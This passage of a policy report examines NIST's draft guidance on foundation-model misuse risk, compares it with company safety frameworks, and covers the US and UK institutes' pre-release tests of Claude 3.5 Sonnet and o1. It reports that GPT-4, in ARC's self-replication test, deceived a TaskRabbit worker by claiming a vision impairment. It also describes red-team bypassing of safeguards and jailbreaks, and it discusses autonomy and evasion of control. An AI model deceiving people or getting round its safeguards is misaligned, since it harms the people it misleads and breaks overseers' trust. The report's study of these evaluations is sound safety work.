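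NIST lets the company decide how much risk is acceptable. In Practice 2.1, the developer sets a threshold for each profile, considering how much the model would cut the cost of the task or increase the number of people who could do it, and weighing any benefits. As a hypothetical example, a company could accept no more than a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that its model enables a novice to carry out an attack that would otherwise have failed. NIST does not ask for a number, so a company could also write its threshold in words.

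The company may also revise its threshold, and NIST gives an increase in expected benefits as one reason to do so. A company could therefore loosen its threshold as its model became more valuable, which is when keeping the threshold would begin to cost it money. If the company had published the original threshold, outsiders would at least notice the change.

Practice 2.2 is to make a roadmap. In the novice example, the company would write down which security measures and safeguards it needs, when they should be ready, and how it would change its plans if the model became dangerous before then.

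### When development should stop

A novice who has the weights can avoid the company's filters and account checks, so NIST treats theft separately from release. Under Practice 3.1, the developer assesses how likely each kind of attacker, including its own staff, is to steal the model. The novice in this profile probably could not break into a large AI company, so the danger is that a more skilled thief steals the weights and posts them online.

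Practice 3.2 is the part of the draft that comes closest to a pause rule. Before developing a model, the company combines its estimate of the model's abilities with the probability of theft. NIST gives no formula, but the simplest way is to multiply the yearly chance of theft by the chance that a stolen copy then leads to a successful novice attack. With invented figures of 5% and 4%:

5% × 4% = 0.2%, or 2 in 1,000

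That is twice the company's threshold. NIST recommends that the company "adjust or halt further development" until the risk of theft is back within the limit. The company might improve its security until the chance of theft falls to 1%, which would cut the risk to 0.4 in 1,000. Or it might change the model, for instance by removing some biological data from the training set, a safeguard NIST lists in an appendix. If this halved the stolen copy's usefulness to novices, from 4% to 2%, and security stayed the same, the risk would be exactly 1 in 1,000.

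Both inputs are the company's own guesses, though. If it initially estimated the chance of theft at 2%, the result would be 0.8 in 1,000 and it would proceed without changes.

NIST also limits Practice 3.2 to models that rely on confidentiality to manage misuse risk. A developer that intends to publish its weights has no need to guard against their theft, so the practice would hardly restrain it during training, and the important decision would come at release. The appendix on safeguards has a broader version that would cover this developer too. Where no practical safeguard is enough, NIST writes, it may be appropriate to change the plan significantly, "or else not develop the model at all".

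### Testing the model and its safeguards

Once a model exists, the developer measures what it can do. NIST suggests starting with cheap automated tests if accurate ones would be expensive, and moving to the expensive ones if the first results are worrying or inconclusive. A developer should not test the novice profile by having people make a weapon, so it needs a harmless task that is similar enough to be informative. It might give untrained volunteers a safe laboratory exercise, half of them with the model and half without. If 3 of 30 succeed without the model and 9 of 30 succeed with it, the model has tripled the success rate on that exercise. The developer would still have to allow for the possibility that the model helps more with the real task than with the substitute. It should also test the model with good tools and skilled prompting, because someone who stole the weights could add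 both.

Practice 4.2 deals with whether people can get past the safeguards. NIST's standard is fairly demanding. To justify a claim that novices are unlikely to misuse the model, the company should confirm that a red team with adequate resources cannot do it either, in realistic conditions. NIST recommends the following for the team:

- outside experts who are meaningfully independent of the developer and have no incentive to fail;
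- a clear goal, with rewards for reaching it;
- at least as much information about the system as an attacker would have;
- extra help or an easier task, if the team has less time or skill than a real attacker;
- possibly legal protection, such as a waiver of the model's terms of service.

The company would also find out how much access the team needs to succeed. For example, the team might need to retrain the model rather than only use it through a website.

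NIST adds that the company should state how long the results should hold, because a real attacker can use any technique that becomes public during that period. This matters a great deal for the novice profile, since a novice is unlikely to invent a jailbreak (a way of making a model ignore its restrictions) but can easily copy one from a website. If a red team fails to bypass the safeguards in March, that is weak evidence about September unless the company has allowed for what others may publish in between.

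### Release and afterwards

Under Objective 5, which covers release, the company works out what access each form of release would give the novice, adds safeguards in proportion to the risk, and gets evidence that they work before relying on them. In Practice 5.3, NIST recommends releasing a model only if the risk is adequately managed, and otherwise modifying, delaying or cancelling the release. It also suggests leaving a margin of safety between the estimated risk and the company's limit, because people will find new ways to misuse the model and get around its safeguards after release.

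In the worked example, suppose the company estimates the risk from people using the released product at 0.5 in 1,000 per year. Adding the remaining theft risk of 0.4 gives 0.9, just under the threshold of 1. NIST advises a larger margin for risks that are more severe or less certain. The risk of a biological attack is both, so a margin of 0.1 looks too small. The company could test for longer, strengthen its safeguards, or offer the model to a small group first.

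After release, the company watches for misuse. An automated filter might flag the novice's questions for a member of staff to review. NIST recommends this arrangement partly because it saves money and protects users' privacy. The company also plans its responses to misuse, such as cutting off access, and may practise them in drills. If it has published the weights, it can do little about the copies people have already downloaded, and NIST asks only that it plan how evidence of misuse will affect its later decisions. Other practices under Objective 6 protect people who report problems. An outside researcher who found a way to get dangerous help from the model could tell the company without being sued or losing her account, and the company might pay her.

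Finally, under Practice 7.1, the company would publish a transparency report and update it regularly, for instance with each major version. The report would describe how the company tested for misuse by novices, what it found and which safeguards it uses, leaving out details that would endanger the public or help people defeat the safeguards. Under the other two practices, the company would share fuller information with independent recipients who could, for example, disclose its failings publicly, and it would send verified reports of misuse to AI incident databases.

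### What the endnotes credit to companies

The draft has 50 endnotes. Four cite companies' safety policies, their reports on particular models, or the promises they made to the White House. A few others cite research papers by company staff, which are weaker evidence that NIST drew on the companies' policies because a research paper does not state a company's policy.

The clearest evidence is endnote 18, which cites Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* and the *AGI Readiness Policy* of a smaller developer, Magic. (Magic was one of twelve companies that had published such a policy by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).) NIST attached the note to one item, the list of threat profiles that a company could share under Practice 1.1.

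The citation fits some of the four policies better than others. Google DeepMind had written thresholds that are almost threat profiles in NIST's sense. One describes a model that significantly helps a non-expert develop known biological threats. It specifies the person, the help and the task, and is nearly identical to the novice profile. OpenAI's "high" grade for weapons is similar. Anthropic had explained that it would write its "threat models" by asking which actors, with what goals, might attempt what type of attack, and then which abilities would make the attack significantly more likely. But it had not yet published the threat models themselves.

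NIST could have taken the method from Anthropic and the examples from the other companies, or both from ordinary security work, where specialists have long described attackers in this way. Endnote 18 shows that AISI staff knew these policies and considered them good examples of what a company might disclose, but not that NIST took its thresholds or its halting rule from them.

Another document that NIST says a company could share is a summary of how it monitors for misuse after release. Endnote 27, attached to this suggestion, cites the policies that Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft published around the UK summit, a policy from Inflection, and a safety update from OpenAI, but nothing from Anthropic. NIST cites these only to show that several companies had already described their monitoring in public. It cites no company for its recommendations on how to monitor, such as automated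 detection followed by human review.

In endnote 32, NIST supports its recommendation to publish the methods and results of pre-release tests by citing OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, Anthropic's report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a research paper by Mary Phuong and colleagues on testing for dangerous abilities. This is a solid case of borrowing because the practice did not begin with the government. OpenAI published its card when it released GPT-4 in March 2023, before the White House commitments. But NIST asked for more than the companies were promising, namely as much detail on data and methods as a developer could give without creating a risk to the public.

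Endnote 35 supports NIST's advice to publish transparency reports and keep them up to date. It cites the September 2023 version of the commitments and the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academic researchers compare how much developers disclose. The advice closely matches the commitments, in which companies had promised to publish reports on their major new models. But the White House had issued the September 2023 version, so NIST was partly citing its own government.

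All four citations are therefore about what a company should publish. Where NIST recommends restraint, it cites other sources or none. For thresholds, it cites *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), a paper by Leonie Koessler and colleagues. For the margin of safety, it cites research on how users improve models after release and how they get past safeguards. It cites nothing for its recommendation to halt development.

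### The draft beside three developer frameworks

The draft can resemble the companies' policies even where NIST does not cite them. The table compares it with the versions in force in July 2024. Anthropic replaced its policy that October, according to its list of versions, and AGORA lists *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* as defunct.

| | NIST draft | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
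|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Company sets one for each threat profile, weighing benefits | Numbered safety levels | Four grades, low to critical, in four categories | Seven Critical Capability Levels in four areas |
| Security of weights | In proportion to misuse risk | At level 3, criminals and terrorists unlikely to succeed; states only at significant expense | Hardened by the time a model scores high without safeguards | Five tiers, four of them matched to RAND's levels; not yet tied to particular abilities |
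| Conditions for halting | Adjust or halt development until theft risk is within the company's limit; release only if risk is managed | Pause training or release until the next level's measures are ready | Release at medium or lower, develop further at high or lower, with safeguards on | Put development or release on hold, or add other protocols |
| Outside testing | Independent external red teams | World-class experts attack level 3 models; no requirement of independence | Independent audits, at intervals the company sets | Still exploring how to involve third parties |
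| Disclosure | Regular public reports; fuller information to independent recipients | Test results after release, where possible | Results go to leadership and the board; no promise to publish them | Still exploring when to alert outside bodies |

NIST's draft was looser than the companies' policies on thresholds and security, and stricter on outside testing and disclosure. This is roughly what one would expect from an agency without enforcement powers, which could not easily tell a company how much risk to accept but could describe how to make that choice open to inspection.

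The draft's approach to halting is close to that of the developers' frameworks, especially Anthropic's. Anthropic separates the danger of merely possessing a model from the danger of letting people use it, and bases training decisions on the first and release decisions on the second. NIST makes the same division between Practice 3.2 and Practice 5.3. Christiano, by then at AISI, is an obvious route by which the idea could have reached the draft, but there are others. The UK Government's list of good practices from October 2023 also recommends setting risk thresholds in advance, attaching protective measures to each, and being prepared to pause if those measures are not in place. Google DeepMind credits the British paper, METR, Anthropic and OpenAI together in a single footnote. By mid-2024 the idea had been published in so many versions that it is impossible to tell from the text alone which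 one NIST used. NIST probably borrowed it, but the source may have been the British government or Christiano himself.

The draft also matches company policies on some smaller points without citing any company. Anthropic had promised to forecast its models' abilities before each training run, and OpenAI had promised safety drills and recommended at least one a year. Anthropic had also described running a simple multiple-choice test first and a thorough one only if the model did well. NIST recommends the same sequence, but it cites three research papers for examples of the simple tests, including *Benchmark Early and Red Team Often* (2024) from the University of California, Berkeley. Running simple tests before thorough ones is common sense in most fields, so this similarity is weak evidence of copying.

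METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, first published the month after the draft, identifies eight themes in the company policies: the threats they cover, security of weights, safeguards at release, conditions for halting, drawing out a model's full capabilities during tests, the timing of tests, accountability, and how to update the policy. The NIST draft covers the first five fairly fully, but it is vague on the timing of tests and has little on accountability besides disclosure.

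### What NIST left out

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had named levels of danger, but NIST adopted none of them. Under its method, two companies could test equally capable models, set different limits and reach opposite decisions while both following the guidance. Shared levels would have prevented that, but NIST would have had to choose among three incompatible sets or invent a fourth. NIST's scope also made shared levels harder to set, because the companies' levels began with catastrophes such as mass casualties, and NIST also wanted to cover sexual images, which already circulate and harm people one at a time.

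The draft also has no testing schedule. NIST recommends reassessing the risk of theft "periodically" and before decisions that may significantly increase a model's dangerous abilities. All three companies had tied their tests to growth in effective compute, and Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase. NIST asks companies to describe their internal process but doesn't recommend one or specify who should decide. Anthropic already had a named officer who reported to the board every quarter, and had promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

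The draft also measured marginal risk against a different baseline from Anthropic's, which left out rivals' language models. NIST tells developers to compare their model with the alternatives open to the attacker, "such as other machine learning models and digital tools". In the novice example, if a competitor had already released an equally helpful model, the company could conclude that its own added almost nothing. That may be a fair account of one company's effect on the world, but it allows the race to the bottom that Anthropic had feared. NIST cites no company here, but it does cite a paper by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues on openly released models and a RAND study of AI in biological attacks. Because its baseline contradicts the best-known company policy, NIST is very unlikely to have copied it from there.

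The draft's largest omission is danger from a model's own conduct. Anthropic tested for early signs of self-replication. OpenAI had a category for autonomy, which included a model copying itself out of the company's systems, and said it would need dependable evidence that a model rated critical would not start dangerous tasks unprompted. The executive order gave evasion of human control as an example of what made a model dual-use. NIST quoted that definition in full, but its own list of dangers reduces this to the risk that models will "aid deception and obfuscation", which is something a person might do with a model. Google DeepMind's framework is closest to NIST's draft on this point, because it treats autonomy as something people might misuse and leaves AI that acts against humans to future versions.

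The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the danger of uncontrollable AI, praised the draft in its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) but said that accidents and misaligned models would need their own guidance. The gap could also have affected the order's reporting duties, because the interim list that named self-replication applied only until NIST issued its guidance. If NIST had finalised this draft and written nothing else on red-teaming, developers might have argued that they no longer had to report self-replication tests.

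### What NIST drew from elsewhere

The draft's general approach comes from NIST's own AI Risk Management Framework, which predates all the companies' safety policies. The framework divides risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), and NIST uses the same four words to describe the draft's purpose. The framework also lets organisations decide how much risk to tolerate. This is a better explanation than any company policy for why the draft lets developers set their own thresholds, because the companies had published fixed levels.

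The attention to sexual imagery did not come from the developer frameworks either. Anthropic had limited its policy to catastrophes and dealt with ordinary misuse elsewhere. According to MeriTalk, Stosz described the images as a current harm and weapons risks as more speculative. NIST recommends removing known images of this kind from training data and cites a Stanford study on finding and removing child abuse material in such data.

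NIST drew on academic researchers for its advice on safe harbours, citing *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red-Teaming* (2024) by Shayne Longpre and colleagues. A safe harbour is a company's promise not to sue outside researchers or close their accounts if they act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. In July 2023 the companies had promised to reward people who reported flaws, and Anthropic had promised a channel for reporting them privately. Neither promise protects a researcher whose tests break the terms of service, as tests of a model's safeguards easily can.

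## The testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, August to December 2024

In its July draft, NIST could only advise developers. On 29 August 2024, its AI Safety Institute (AISI) announced that it had signed separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic, which gave it a way to examine their models directly. AISI's director, Elizabeth Kelly, called the agreements "just the start" in NIST's announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

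### What the memoranda provided

Under each memorandum, AISI would get access to the company's major new models before and after their public release. AISI and the company would also research together how to measure a model's abilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. AISI planned to work with the UK AI Safety Institute to suggest safety improvements to both companies. The two institutes had signed a partnership in April 2024, as MeriTalk reported.

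NIST announced these terms without publishing the memoranda, so outsiders lacked details that would determine how useful the testing was. They did not know which models counted as major, how long AISI would have to test each one, or whether a company could veto publication of the results. They also did not know whether AISI staff would receive a version without trained refusals, which can hide what a model is able to do. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding.

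The companies may have had political as well as scientific reasons to sign. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) noted that the agreements came during a growing push for regulation, including a controversial AI bill in California. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the testing, and SC Magazine's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute* quoted him as saying it was important "that this happens at the national level". He did not mention California, but a company that disliked state rules had an interest in showing that voluntary federal testing worked.

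NIST said the evaluations would build on Biden's executive order and on the companies' voluntary commitments. Neither had given government staff access to a model. The closest precedents for such access were in the companies' own practice and in Britain.

### Outside testing before the agreements

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts the same month, according to its *GPT-4 System Card*. More than 50 people took part, from fields such as cybersecurity, chemistry, nuclear risk, law and education. They tested early versions of the model and later ones with some safeguards in place, and OpenAI used their findings to decide what to fix. OpenAI chose the subjects and the testers, and acknowledged that its choices favoured people with ties to English-speaking Western countries and risks that already worried academics and AI companies.

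The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the non-profit that had given Anthropic the idea for its policy, was one of the testers. It tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help. Its staff connected the model to a simple program that let it run code and hand work to copies of itself, then set it tasks such as installing another language model on a new server. In one task, GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment.

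ARC concluded that the versions it tested were ineffective at replicating themselves. But it could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the task), and it did not have access to the final version, which was better at solving problems and could handle longer texts. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to do its own fine-tuning and test the released version before anyone could judge that version reliably.

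By 2024 OpenAI was using more external testers. Over 100 of them, speaking 45 languages between them, tested successive versions of GPT-4o from early March to late June, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*. OpenAI linked the card's publication to its promises to the White House, so by then a federal initiative was also shaping what the company published.

The UK was the first of the two governments to test models before release. In May 2024, UK AISI wrote that it had already tested a frontier model before its developer deployed it. It linked this work to the testing agreement from the November 2023 summit of governments and developers at Bletchley Park. In June, Anthropic gave the institute a near-final version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the institute passed its results to AISI in Washington. *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute* (Hersey, 2024) called Anthropic's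 move rare and reported that the UK institute had apparently received models only from Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Anthropic's safety policy did not require any of this testing, because the new model fell short of the fourfold increase in effective compute that would have triggered a full round. Anthropic explained in its *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* that it tested anyway, in keeping with its commitments to the White House, the G7 and the Seoul summit. It set "thresholds of concern" in advance. If the model had crossed one, a council of Anthropic staff and outside experts would have met to decide whether the model needed more tests or stronger protection. The model crossed none of them, and Anthropic kept it at level 2.

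Zach Stein-Perlman, in an Effective Altruism Forum post titled *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, suspected that the British testers had been given only the shallowest access. He inferred this because Anthropic would have mentioned deeper access and had described its methods for getting past the model's refusals as internal. He called the arrangement better than nothing, but warned that testers with shallow access could miss dangerous abilities that users would later find with more time and better techniques.

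The memoranda appear to have two sources. In August 2022, OpenAI began having outsiders test a model before its release. The companies promised such testing in the commitments of July 2023, which NIST named in its announcement, so outside testing can be counted as a borrowing from developers. The idea that government staff should do the testing came through Britain and the Bletchley summit. Jackson reported that Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, said the American work would build on the British test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Jackson also traced the partnership between the two institutes to commitments made at the summit.

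### How the two institutes tested

In September 2024, OpenAI said it had given both institutes early access to a research version of o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. But the institutes' first joint results were for an Anthropic model. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* appeared on 19 November, four weeks after the model's release. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* followed on 18 December, 13 days after o1's release.

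The testing was joint in that the institutes ran separate tests, compared methods and published together. They tested Sonnet in four domains: biology, cyberattack, software and AI development, and safeguards. They tested o1 in the same domains except safeguards. The four domains are close to those the UK institute had used that April to test publicly available models: cyber, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and autonomous systems. They match NIST's own July draft less closely. The draft did not list AI development among its dangers, but it did list sexual imagery, and the institutes tested nothing related to that.

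According to the technical report on Sonnet (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), staff had a limited period of access and first ran trial versions of the tests on a set of practice tasks. They checked the results for faults that might make the model look weaker than it was, such as a confusing prompt or broken software, and fixed them before running the full set. In many of the tests the model worked as an agent, meaning that a program repeatedly sent it the task and a record of its steps so far, ran whatever command it proposed in a sealed-off computer, and sent back the result. The model passed a cyber challenge if at least one of ten attempts worked, on the reasoning that a real user could also keep trying.

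The American tests came mostly from public collections that university researchers and others had built. The UK institute had written 32 of its 47 cyber challenges privately, so models were less likely to have seen the answers in training. For Sonnet, British staff also measured how much human help the model needed to finish three challenges. For o1, AISI had help from a group of government specialists that no company could easily have recruited. Staff from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with the cyber tests, and staff from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology.

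Both institutes compared each new model with publicly available ones to understand its likely impact given what people could already use. They compared the upgraded Sonnet with its June predecessor, o1-preview and GPT-4o, and compared o1 with those models and the upgraded Sonnet. This matches NIST's version of marginal risk, which includes rivals' models in the baseline. Anthropic's framework, the best known from a developer, had left them out, so on this point AISI followed its own draft instead.

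### What they found

The scores below are for models from late 2024 and are now mainly of historical interest. In each pair, the second column gives the best score among the comparison models.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison | o1 | Best comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public cyber challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: cyber tasks for technical non-experts | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
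| UK: cyber tasks for apprentices | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving a machine-learning model, where 100% is the best human improvement | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Most of the gaps are small. The UK institute defined an apprentice as someone with one to three years of professional experience in cybersecurity, and it had only 14 tasks at that level when it tested Sonnet. The upgraded model's lead of 36% to 29% is therefore a difference of one task. When the institutes tested the same Sonnet model again in December as a comparison for o1, it scored 46% on 13 apprentice tasks. Its score on the American cyber challenges rose from 32.5% to 35% between the two reports, which is also a difference of one task. Differences this small are weak evidence of which model is more capable, and NIST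 warned that they might fall within the margin of error.

The clearest difference was o1's result on the American cyber challenges. It solved 18 of the 40, including every one that any comparison model solved and three in cryptography that none of them did. It solved none that had taken the first human team more than 75 minutes in the original competitions. The standard error was about eight percentage points, so the lead might not hold on a different set of challenges. The second technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) gives o1's score on the apprentice tasks inconsistently, as 46% in the summary and 36% in the detailed results. NIST's page gives 36%.

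AISI tested the models' biological abilities with multiple-choice questions about practical research and compared the models with human experts. The upgraded Sonnet did significantly worse than the experts at planning cloning experiments, answering questions on laboratory protocols and reading scientific figures, but roughly matched them at reading tables. It did slightly better than the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences once it had software tools. o1 performed about as well as the best comparison models, and tools helped it in the same way. The UK institute also tested both models' biological abilities but published nothing about them.

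Both institutes tested built-in safeguards in the upgraded Sonnet and found that people could routinely get round them, in line with earlier research on other AI systems.

### What the institutes would not conclude

Both technical reports carry a disclaimer that readers should not take the results as a sign that any system is "safe or appropriate for release". The institutes called their findings preliminary and said that more time and resources would give firmer ones. They also spent much less on running each model than it would cost to pay a person to do the same work, so the scores could understate what a determined user might achieve. They had tuned their agents to work especially well with the two Sonnet models, which could have made the other models in that round look worse.

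The o1 results need even more caution. OpenAI supplied a version that lacked some of the protections planned for the public release and often made mistakes when calling software tools or formatting its answers. Staff adapted their programs to help it recover, but said that a version better suited to using tools might do better on many tests. The UK institute would not estimate the upper limit of o1's cyber abilities. Most of the institute's challenges were at non-expert or apprentice level, only two were at expert level, and none came close to the skill of state hackers.

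AISI's tests for the most dangerous uses were also indirect. Its biology questions measured skill at ordinary research and left out knowledge of weapons. AISI acknowledged that studies of people doing laboratory tasks with a model's help would be a better guide to real-world effects. NIST's July draft had given developers similar advice.

### What changed for the companies

The largest change was who chose the tests. For GPT-4, OpenAI had chosen the topics and the testers, and could decide what to publish about their work. In late 2024 the institutes chose their own questions and methods, used tasks the developers had not written, and ran the same tests on competing companies' models. The companies still supplied the models and, as far as the public record shows, decided which version to send and when.

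The institutes shared their initial findings with each company before release. Neither company had publicly promised to wait for those findings or act on them, and NIST's summaries do not mention any change by either company in response. OpenAI (2024) continued to base its decisions on its own grades, and published the release limit from its 2023 framework again with the o1 system card. Anthropic's 2023 policy required safeguards to withstand expert attackers only from level 3, and the company had placed the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at level 2. If the upgraded version was also at level 2, the weaknesses the institutes found were no reason to delay it under that policy.

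The public learned more about these tests than about ARC's 2023 tests of GPT-4, which were known mainly from a few paragraphs in OpenAI's own document. For Sonnet and o1, the institutes published long technical reports with their methods, error estimates and scores for named competitors. But they published them after people had begun using the models, and they did not publish the advice that AISI had said it would give the companies. OpenAI left the institutes' results out of the o1 system card, though it noted that they had tested a version of the model.

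Supporters could reasonably call this independent checking. AISI's staff earned nothing from a successful release, and they published results that a company's marketing would have left out. NIST reported, for example, that an older model had beaten o1 by 17 percentage points on the British software engineering tasks. *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, from the Center for AI Policy, a group that campaigned for stricter AI rules, argued that the Sonnet findings showed how important AISI's work was. Clark said working with AISI strengthened Anthropic's ability to "identify and mitigate risks", according to FedScoop.

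The main objection to the agreements is that AISI had no authority over releases. It could only report its findings to the companies, and it said explicitly that these should not be read as a verdict on a release. It also depended on the companies' goodwill for access to the next model, which could have tempted it to soften its reports. The published findings on safeguards are some evidence that it did not. Stein-Perlman's worry about shallow access is harder to dismiss, because the terms were secret and the institutes said they had too little time.

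The measurements were independent, more so than any the companies had arranged before, but the companies still made the decisions, as their safety frameworks provided. NIST's July draft had gone further than AISI could under the memoranda, advising developers to delay or cancel a release if they could not manage the risk. The companies and the testing centre later renegotiated the two memoranda, and the centre signed agreements with other developers in May 2026.

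## Public comments and the second NIST draft, September 2024 to March 2025

While AISI was arranging access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, outside experts commented on NIST's July draft on misuse. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA 2024), a trade body with nearly 400 member companies, sent its letter on 9 September 2024, eleven days after AISI announced the access agreements. Five researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit in Oxford, wrote a longer response in a personal capacity, *Comments on the Initial Public Draft of NIST AI 800-1* (Schuett, Williams et al. 2024). Both responses welcomed the draft as a first step, but SIIA asked NIST to expect less of developers, while the GovAI researchers wanted it to expect more of the strongest developers and less of everyone else.

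### What the commenters wanted changed

SIIA's main complaint was that NIST had presumed "a degree of uniformity" among dual-use foundation models. Its chief example was that models differ in openness. Some companies offer a model only through a website, some let customers retrain it, and some publish the weights for anyone to download. Once the weights are public, the developer has little control over what people do with them. SIIA therefore thought Objective 5 of the draft, which told developers to widen access only when they had managed the misuse risk, would be extremely hard for any developer to meet and perhaps impossible for one that publishes its weights.

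SIIA also predicted that people would take "managing" a risk to mean reducing the chance of harm to zero. The July draft gives little support for that reading, since NIST let each company set its own limit on risk and wrote that its practices could not guarantee against misuse. SIIA had stronger grounds to worry that a practice NIST called voluntary could become compulsory before anyone knew how to carry it out, because policymakers had begun to write NIST guidance into statutes such as Colorado's AI law.

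As a remedy, SIIA pointed to a report on models with widely available weights by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce Department agency. NTIA had recommended judging such models by their marginal risk, so that the government would not restrict them more tightly than alternatives with a similar balance of risks and benefits.

The GovAI researchers also wanted NIST to treat developers differently, but based on how capable their models were. They estimated that developers had publicly released at least 180 models with tens of billions of parameters, or about 120 without the narrow ones, such as models trained only on biological sequences. They thought few of these, if any, posed a serious risk. Because the order's definition did not say what counted as "high levels of performance" at dangerous tasks, cautious companies might follow the whole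 draft for harmless models. NIST could reduce the confusion by naming some models that were probably covered, such as any trained with more than 10^26 operations, and some that were not, such as models that handle only images. One of the five researchers, Markus Anderljung, had co-written the 2023 paper that used 10^26 operations as its example of a threshold.

Both submissions asked for guidance covering the rest of the supply chain. SIIA observed that measuring misuse risk depends heavily on who uses a model and how, and that responsibility for managing the risk extends beyond the first developer, particularly for open models. It wanted the misuse guidelines to cover the whole life of a system, as NIST's Generative AI Profile had. The GovAI researchers suggested that businesses adapting a model should consider following the guidelines too, and that developers would benefit from choosing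 responsible providers of computing power.

SIIA quoted NIST's own caveats about measurement. NIST had opened the draft with a list of things that nobody could yet measure well, then recommended practices that depended on measuring them. SIIA wanted technical guidance for every practice and the label "aspirational" on any practice that had none. The GovAI researchers advised against deciding whether to release a model by comparing its estimated risk with a risk threshold, meaning a limit on the probability and severity of harm. They wanted NIST to discuss thresholds more broadly and to include capability thresholds, paired with adequate protections. A company can test whether its model helps novices with a laboratory exercise, but any estimate of the yearly chance of a successful attack is mostly guesswork.

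The GovAI researchers also asked for several additions. They wanted developers of the most capable models to prepare a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use) before release. They also wanted developers to validate their tests, plan how to monitor AI agents that pursue goals with little instruction, and report some information directly to the government. MIRI had separately asked for guidance on accidents and misaligned models.

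### Should NIST have borrowed more, or less?

In their comments, GovAI researchers in effect asked NIST to borrow more from developers' safety policies, and to do so openly. They wanted NIST to tell developers of the most capable models to adopt a safety framework of the kind that 16 companies had promised at Seoul. They argued that more companies would follow the guidance if it was compatible with their existing promises, because following it would cost them less. They also suggested replacing NIST's phrase "capabilities of concern" with "dangerous capabilities", partly because Anthropic and OpenAI already used it.

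SIIA, whose members include AI developers, did not object to the companies' influence on the draft, but its argument about uniformity still counts against copying their practices. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had written their frameworks for models whose weights they meant to keep private. They could monitor what customers did, close an account or withdraw a model. A developer that publishes its weights can do none of this to the copies people have downloaded. Practices that are easy for the companies that invented them may therefore be difficult or meaningless for others, and that difference would matter if a law adopted NIST's guidance.

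### The National Security Memorandum

On 24 October 2024, before NIST had revised the draft, Biden signed a National Security Memorandum on AI, a written instruction to federal agencies. It told AISI to "issue guidance for AI developers on how to test, evaluate, and manage risks" from dual-use foundation models. This provision, which NIST quotes in the second draft, gave AISI a further reason to finish the guidance. Executive Order 14110 had already required guidelines on red-teaming, but it assigned them to the Secretary of Commerce, while the memorandum named AISI.

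In its introduction, NIST listed the memorandum as a basis for the guidelines, along with the order and the National AI Initiative Act. It also changed its description of their subject, from people deliberately misusing models "to cause harm" in July to harm to public safety or national security in January. Much of the new material concerns weapons and cyberattacks, although the guidelines still covered child abuse images and intimate images of real people.

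### How the second draft changed

AISI released the second draft on 15 January 2025, five days before Biden left office. It has 64 numbered pages, more than half of them appendices. It kept the seven objectives but renamed them.

| | July 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anticipate potential misuse risk | Identify potential misuse risk |
| 2 | Establish plans for managing misuse risk | Plan to manage misuse risk |
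| 3 | Manage the risks of model theft | Protect the model from unauthorized access (if necessary) |
| 4 | Measure misuse risk | Measure misuse risk associated with model deployments |
| 5 | Ensure that misuse risk is managed before deploying foundation models | Mitigate misuse risk before deployments |
| 6 | Collect and respond to information about misuse after deployment | Monitor and respond to misuse |
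| 7 | Provide appropriate transparency about misuse risk | Disclose misuse risk management practices |

Some of the new names matter less than they seem to. The text under the July heading already contained the qualification that "if necessary" adds to the new name, so the phrase is not a new concession to open developers, who have no reason to guard weights they intend to publish. The change to Objective 5 from "ensure" to "mitigate" is more substantial, because a company can mitigate a risk without reducing it to an acceptable level.

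NIST also made marginal risk central to the document. In the July draft, one recommendation had told developers to compare their model with the alternatives available to an attacker. In the January draft, the section on scope said that the whole document "applies to the additional or novel misuse risk that a model introduces". NIST cited the NTIA report that SIIA had recommended. The baseline still includes other companies' models, which Anthropic had left out of its own baseline to avoid a race to the bottom.

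SIIA got part of what it wanted on measurement. NIST conceded in a new footnote that some objectives may be "difficult to fully achieve based on the state of the science", in which case the practices may only help a developer get closer to them. It did not say which objectives. It had already called every objective "aspirational" in the July draft, and in the second draft it changed that word to "target".

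A new section gives roles to eight kinds of actor besides the developer:

- compute providers, such as cloud companies, can protect the weights they store;
- platforms that host models can set terms of service and report misuse;
- businesses that adapt a model, build on it or deploy it can start from the developer's own information about its risks;
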